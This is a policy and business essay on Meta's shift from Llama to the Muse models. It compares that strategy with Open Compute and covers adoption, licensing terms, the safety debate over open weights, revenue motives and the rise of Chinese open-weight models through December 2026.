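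Zuckerberg confirmed to Thompson that Meta had held talks with other companies about sharing the cost of training Llama, but said that "so far it hasn't come together." He was budgeting for Meta to pay the full cost. Amazon had little reason to contribute, since it already offered Llama to its cloud customers and would probably get the next version without paying for the training. OCP largely avoids this problem because each member pays for its own engineering and machines. Thompson still thought in mid-2025 that Microsoft should consider helping to fund Llama, because Microsoft risked depending entirely on OpenAI for its models. Meanwhile, companies that Zuckerberg had expected to adopt Llama to save money had started building their own models. This was a bad sign for the comparison, because he had claimed that the industry standardized on Meta's design with Open Compute.

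### Nobody can recall released weights

Open Compute is evidence about cost but not about safety, because there are few ways to misuse a published rack design. Facebook could release its drawings in 2011 without worrying much about who would read them.

Models are different because they can help people do harm, and releasing the weights weakens the usual safeguards. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but Patel pointed out that anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. He asked Zuckerberg to imagine a future model that could look at someone's failed attempt to grow smallpox and explain what to change. A company that keeps such a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and close accounts, although some users will get around its safeguards. After releasing the weights, it can publish a safer version but can't remove the old one from other people's computers.

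Zuckerberg agreed that some people would remove the protections, but he argued in the interview and again in the July 2024 essay that wide access lets larger actors keep smaller bad ones in check. A hacker with a weak model will have less success against a system that a stronger model defends. He worried more about an untrustworthy government or company having far more powerful AI than everyone else, and thought good open models were probably the best protection against that. He also compared AI to open-source software, where many people can find a flaw and the fix can spread quickly to banks, hospitals and governments.

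The reply is most convincing for computer security, because defenders can use AI to find and repair the same holes attackers look for. Patel asked whether biological weapons work that way, and Zuckerberg admitted he didn't know. He suggested leaving some knowledge out of training, but said a sufficiently bad actor could still be a risk if nobody had an AI to counter them. Large defenders also may not need open weights. A big bank can pay for access to a strong closed model and use it against small attackers, who couldn't modify a powerful model of their own if the weights were closed. Open weights do more for people a closed provider refuses to serve, and they offer some protection if the provider abuses its power.

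Lambert sided with Zuckerberg in July 2024, but only for the models of the time. He wanted scientists and regulators to be able to study models close to the state of the art, and he thought that restricting open models before anyone could measure near-catastrophic risks would do the United States more harm than good. In his essay, Zuckerberg proposed judging a model by whether it helps people do more harm than they could with information quickly found through a search engine. That test gets harder to pass as models get better at guiding people through difficult tasks.

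Patel also wanted Meta to write down in advance which dangerous abilities would stop a release. Zuckerberg called this a fair point about the most extreme risks, but said Meta was focusing on everyday harms such as fraud and violence. By July 2025 he was more cautious. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, reports that he cited the risks of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as a reason to be selective. In his August 2026 essay he again argued for wide access, with "balance of power as the foundation of safety" (quoted in Constellation Research's article on the release of Muse Glimmer).

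## Did Llama become a standard as Open Compute did?

Llama was the leading family of open-weight models for about two years, but Chinese models have since taken its place. In his July 2024 essay, Zuckerberg predicted that Llama would be the most advanced model in the industry from 2025. He also expected open models in general to become the standard, and that forecast has been closer to right.

### How widely developers adopted Llama

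When Zuckerberg wrote the essay, Llama had mostly caught up with closed models in speed and accuracy, according to Fortune (2024). In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a closed model had first matched each major open-weight model's score. By that measure, the largest Llama 3.1 model was 71 days behind at its release. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025, was 130 days behind.

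In March 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Llama had passed 1 billion downloads. Download counts overstate use. A company that installs a model on 100 servers may download it 100 times, and someone who tries it once counts as much as a business that depends on it. But the big cloud companies all hosted Llama, and outsiders built a lot of software around it. The program llama.cpp began as a way to run the first Llama on an ordinary computer, and Ollama made this easier for beginners.

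Both programs kept their names, but they now run models from many companies, which made it easy to leave Llama. A company that fills a data center with Open Rack cabinets keeps them for years, and the next servers it buys have to fit them. But a developer who uses Llama through a hosting company can often switch to another model by changing a line of code.

Many developers seem to have switched away from Llama. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) listed the key open-weight releases since 2023. Meta made four of the seven up to July 2024, but none of the eleven after that. Ten of those came from Chinese companies and one from OpenAI. The list is one researcher's selection, but his omission of Llama 4 is significant.

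### No figure for Meta's savings

Meta claimed that Open Compute saved it $1.2 billion and then "nearly $2 billion", but it has published no estimate of what it saved by releasing Llama. Zuckerberg gave examples of outside help, such as quantization and chip tuning, but never said how much money they saved. Meta may have saved money without announcing it, but Facebook announced its first hardware savings less than three years after it founded Open Compute, and Llama is almost four years old.

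Meta has published modest engineering results for its large open model, and it did much of the work itself. In PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a team at Meta describes new kernels, the small programs that run single operations on a chip. On Nvidia hardware, some ran nearly four times as fast as existing versions and others only 3 percent faster. On AMD's MI350 chip, the whole model did 3 percent more work in the same time, presumably because these operations take up little of its running time.

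In his 2024 example, Zuckerberg imagined outsiders finding a 10 percent improvement, but here Meta's own engineers found a 3 percent improvement on one chip and gave the result away. Meta could still benefit if others adapt the kernels to more chips, which the design allows.

### From Llama 4 to Muse

Zuckerberg had expected Llama to take the lead in 2025, but Llama 4, released that April, disappointed developers. Meta had promoted a high ranking on LMArena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers, but it had earned that ranking with a separate version tuned for conversation. The version it released ranked far lower. Meta also previewed a much larger model, Behemoth, but didn't release it with the others. All this gave outsiders less reason to work on Llama.

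Meta then rebuilt its AI work. In June 2025 it put $14.3 billion into Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and hired the company's founder, Alexandr Wang, according to Inside Telecom's *Meta’s AI Ambitions Collide the Open-Source Dream*. Wang joined the new Meta Superintelligence Labs.

In his July 30 letter, Zuckerberg promised to be careful about what Meta open-sourced. Bellan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models* that he still wanted to share the benefits of superintelligence "as broadly as possible." A Meta spokesperson told reporters to expect a mix of open and closed models, and pointed out that the company had never released everything it built.

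The new lab's first model, Muse Spark, was closed. Since then Meta has released some models and sold access to others:

| Date | Model | What outsiders could get |
|---|---|---|
| April 8, 2026 | Muse Spark | No weights |
| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Paid access, no weights |
| August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Paid access |
| August 10, 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Weights, under the Apache 2.0 license |
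| September 2, 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | No weights at launch |
| October 15, 2026 | Muse Spark Open, a version of Muse Spark 1.2 | Weights, under Meta's own license |

Zuckerberg said from the start that the Muse family would include open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Meta has released no Llama model since Llama 4, the newest version listed on its developer site.

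### The terms of the open releases

Muse Glimmer has about 30 billion weights and runs on a single consumer graphics card. Meta trained it by distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, in this case Muse Spark. Its license sets almost no conditions.

On the same day, Meta promised to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2. It did so in October, announcing the release in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The model has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them for each token. According to PyTorch, it shares a base model with the newer Muse Spark 1.3, so Meta gave away more than the version number suggests.

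Meta describes the license for Muse Spark Open as having "limited commercial terms." Many developers can use the model for free, but a company that sells inference needs a separate agreement once it passes a $20 million revenue threshold, according to Lambert. The model also comes with an acceptable-use policy and a "Built with Muse" label requirement, though he says labeling rules have mostly not stuck. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a similar revenue threshold. OCP charges manufacturers nothing, however many racks they sell, while Meta's threshold applies to the companies that could compete with its own paid service.

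For its partnership with Apple, Meta tuned Muse Spark Open for MLX, Apple's software for running models on its own chips. Two Mac Studio desktops with M5 Ultra chips can hold the whole model in about a terabyte of memory, which leaves little more than one byte per weight. In Meta's tests, the model fixed bugs in an iPhone app and edited video while running only on the two machines. Meta's announcement mentions neither payments nor a plan to put Muse into Apple's own products. For now, the partnership mostly gives people a reason to buy expensive Macs, which fits Thompson's 2023 prediction that Apple would gain from open models.

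### Why did Meta close its best models?

Zuckerberg attributed the gap in open releases to timing, writing in August 2026 that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon" now that its new lab was up and running. A new lab may well need time to prepare a model for release, but Meta had finished Muse Spark by April and chose to launch it without releasing the weights.

Muse Spark was not too weak to release, either. *Life After Llama* reports that it placed fourth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks, with a score of 52. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 57, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53. All three are closed, so by this index Meta had a better model than any open-weight developer and kept it closed.

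Meta's weak position helps explain why it came back to open weights, since a company that is behind has less to lose by giving its model away. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggests that Meta wanted to regain momentum after falling short of OpenAI and Anthropic, and to reassure investors. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) also treats the move as a new start for a struggling strategy.

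In the July 2025 letter, Zuckerberg stressed safety as the reason. Among other dangers, he warned that AI could become "a force focused on replacing large swaths of society" (Fortune, 2025). Whether this happens depends mainly on how companies use AI, and keeping weights private does little to prevent it.

Misuse is a better reason for caution, and Meta prepared for it. It gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because someone running the model at home doesn't have the filters Meta puts around its own service. This may account for some of the delay. But Meta decided a later, stronger version was safe enough to release in October, so safety alone probably didn't keep the first one closed in April. Zuckerberg had also become less worried by then. He was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks others raised, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg*.

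Revenue is a stronger explanation. In July, Meta began charging developers for Muse Spark 1.1, at prices meant to challenge OpenAI and Anthropic (Aragon Research, *Meta Monetizes AI with Muse Spark 1.1 Developer Release*). The premise that openness costs Meta no revenue no longer holds, because when Meta releases the weights of a model it also sells, some customers will run the model themselves or buy from a cheaper host.

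Meta also needs the money more than it did in 2024. Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, notes that Meta's operating margin had fallen from 43 percent to 31 percent and its free cash flow to $784 million in the latest quarter. He adds that Meta still describes "substantially all" of its revenue as advertising. So the sales it loses today are probably small for its size, and the sales it expects later matter more.

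The model has also become more of a product, as Zuckerberg told Patel it might. Muse is the basis for Meta's assistant in its apps and glasses, and Meta sells a coding tool called Muse Code. This explanation is hard to separate from revenue, because a company can charge for a model only when people want the model itself. The two explanations together fit the releases best, because Meta gives away a model small enough for a laptop, limits who can resell a big one, and sells the newest. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that when Muse Spark 1.3 came out in September, Meta would not say whether it would ever release the weights.

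Siegler had expected something like this in April. After Axios reported that open versions would come later, he wrote in *Meta's "Open"-ish New AI Models* that it felt like "the same proprietary playbook everyone else follows."

Paid access can also bring Meta training data. Vercel, a cloud platform, offers Muse Spark 1.2 at a much lower price to customers who let Meta train on their prompts and the model's answers. People who download open weights don't have to send anything back. Zuckerberg's argument relied on outsiders to improve Meta's models, and a cheap closed service works better than open weights for this kind of improvement.

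### The August 2026 essay

Zuckerberg published *The Future is for Everyone* on the day Meta released Muse Glimmer. It is roughly 6,500 words long and never mentions Open Compute or any savings Meta could expect from openness. Its case for open models rests on the balance of power and American leadership.

The balance-of-power argument uses the example of a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had such a lawyer, they would have an unfair advantage in court, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. Zuckerberg applies the same reasoning to hackers, businesses and governments, and concludes that AI should be as widely available as possible.

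This supports wide access, but not necessarily open weights. Meta could give everyone a superintelligent lawyer through an app and still own the model. The essay promises free versions for billions of people and an auction for extra computing power. Daly compares this to giving everyone "a terminal connected to the king's computer." Open weights would answer his objection better than a free app does, because Meta can't switch off a copy on someone else's machine.

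Zuckerberg's argument about American leadership is specifically about open models, which he expects to make up a large share of the AI used worldwide. He wants the United States and its allies to build the best ones. He complains that American labs face more restrictions on training data than foreign labs. He would remove those restrictions and protect distillation, but wouldn't stop Americans from using foreign open models. Nolan reads this as a response to DeepSeek and Moonshot.

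One passage is hard to reconcile with the 2024 essay, in which Zuckerberg argued that a release gives away little because competition is so close. He now writes that AI companies copy each other within months, but that people always want the most advanced model, so "maintaining even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable." If so, Meta gives up a lot by releasing its newest model's weights immediately, and much less by waiting. It waited a little over two months to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2.

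Zuckerberg's expectations about efficiency changed too. In 2024 he hoped that outsiders would make models 10 percent cheaper to run. In the new essay he suggests that an AI system improving itself could, in theory, get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. If Meta's own models can produce gains like that, Meta needs outside help much less.

Zuckerberg may still believe the Open Compute argument, but he was writing for the public and for politicians, who have little reason to care about Meta's computing bill. According to Heath (2026), in *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto*, Zuckerberg also saw the essay partly as a recruiting pitch, and published it when he did because he thought Meta was close to much stronger models.

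### Which open-weight models developers use now

On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337 on the index that Raschka uses. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model available to the public, scored 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights in November, slightly less than Llama 3.1 had been. Open-weight models are about as close to the best closed ones as they were when Zuckerberg made his forecast, but Meta no longer makes the best open-weight model.

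Businesses now use open models for serious work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. They think nobody did valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, despite the attention it got. They add that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, handles more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's paid service for developers at the end of March.

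Price is part of the appeal of open models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the best one was three points behind the leading closed model, at 60 percent of the price. In the ranking it used, closed models held the top four places on September 1, and open-weight models held the next four.

No single model has become the standard. DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and Alibaba's Qwen all have followings, much as Gruber expected when he compared models to programming languages.

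American companies were far behind Chinese ones in open-weight models until the autumn. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, counted more than 20 Chinese open-weight models that were better than any Western one, leaving aside Muse Spark Open and Beam, the first model from the American startup Reflection. He estimated that those two releases cut the gap between the best American and Chinese models roughly in half. In October, Muse Spark Open was the strongest American open-weight model by a wide margin, but Amazon released the weights of Ergo on December 1, and by December 3 Ergo was ahead. It was still about three months behind the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro.
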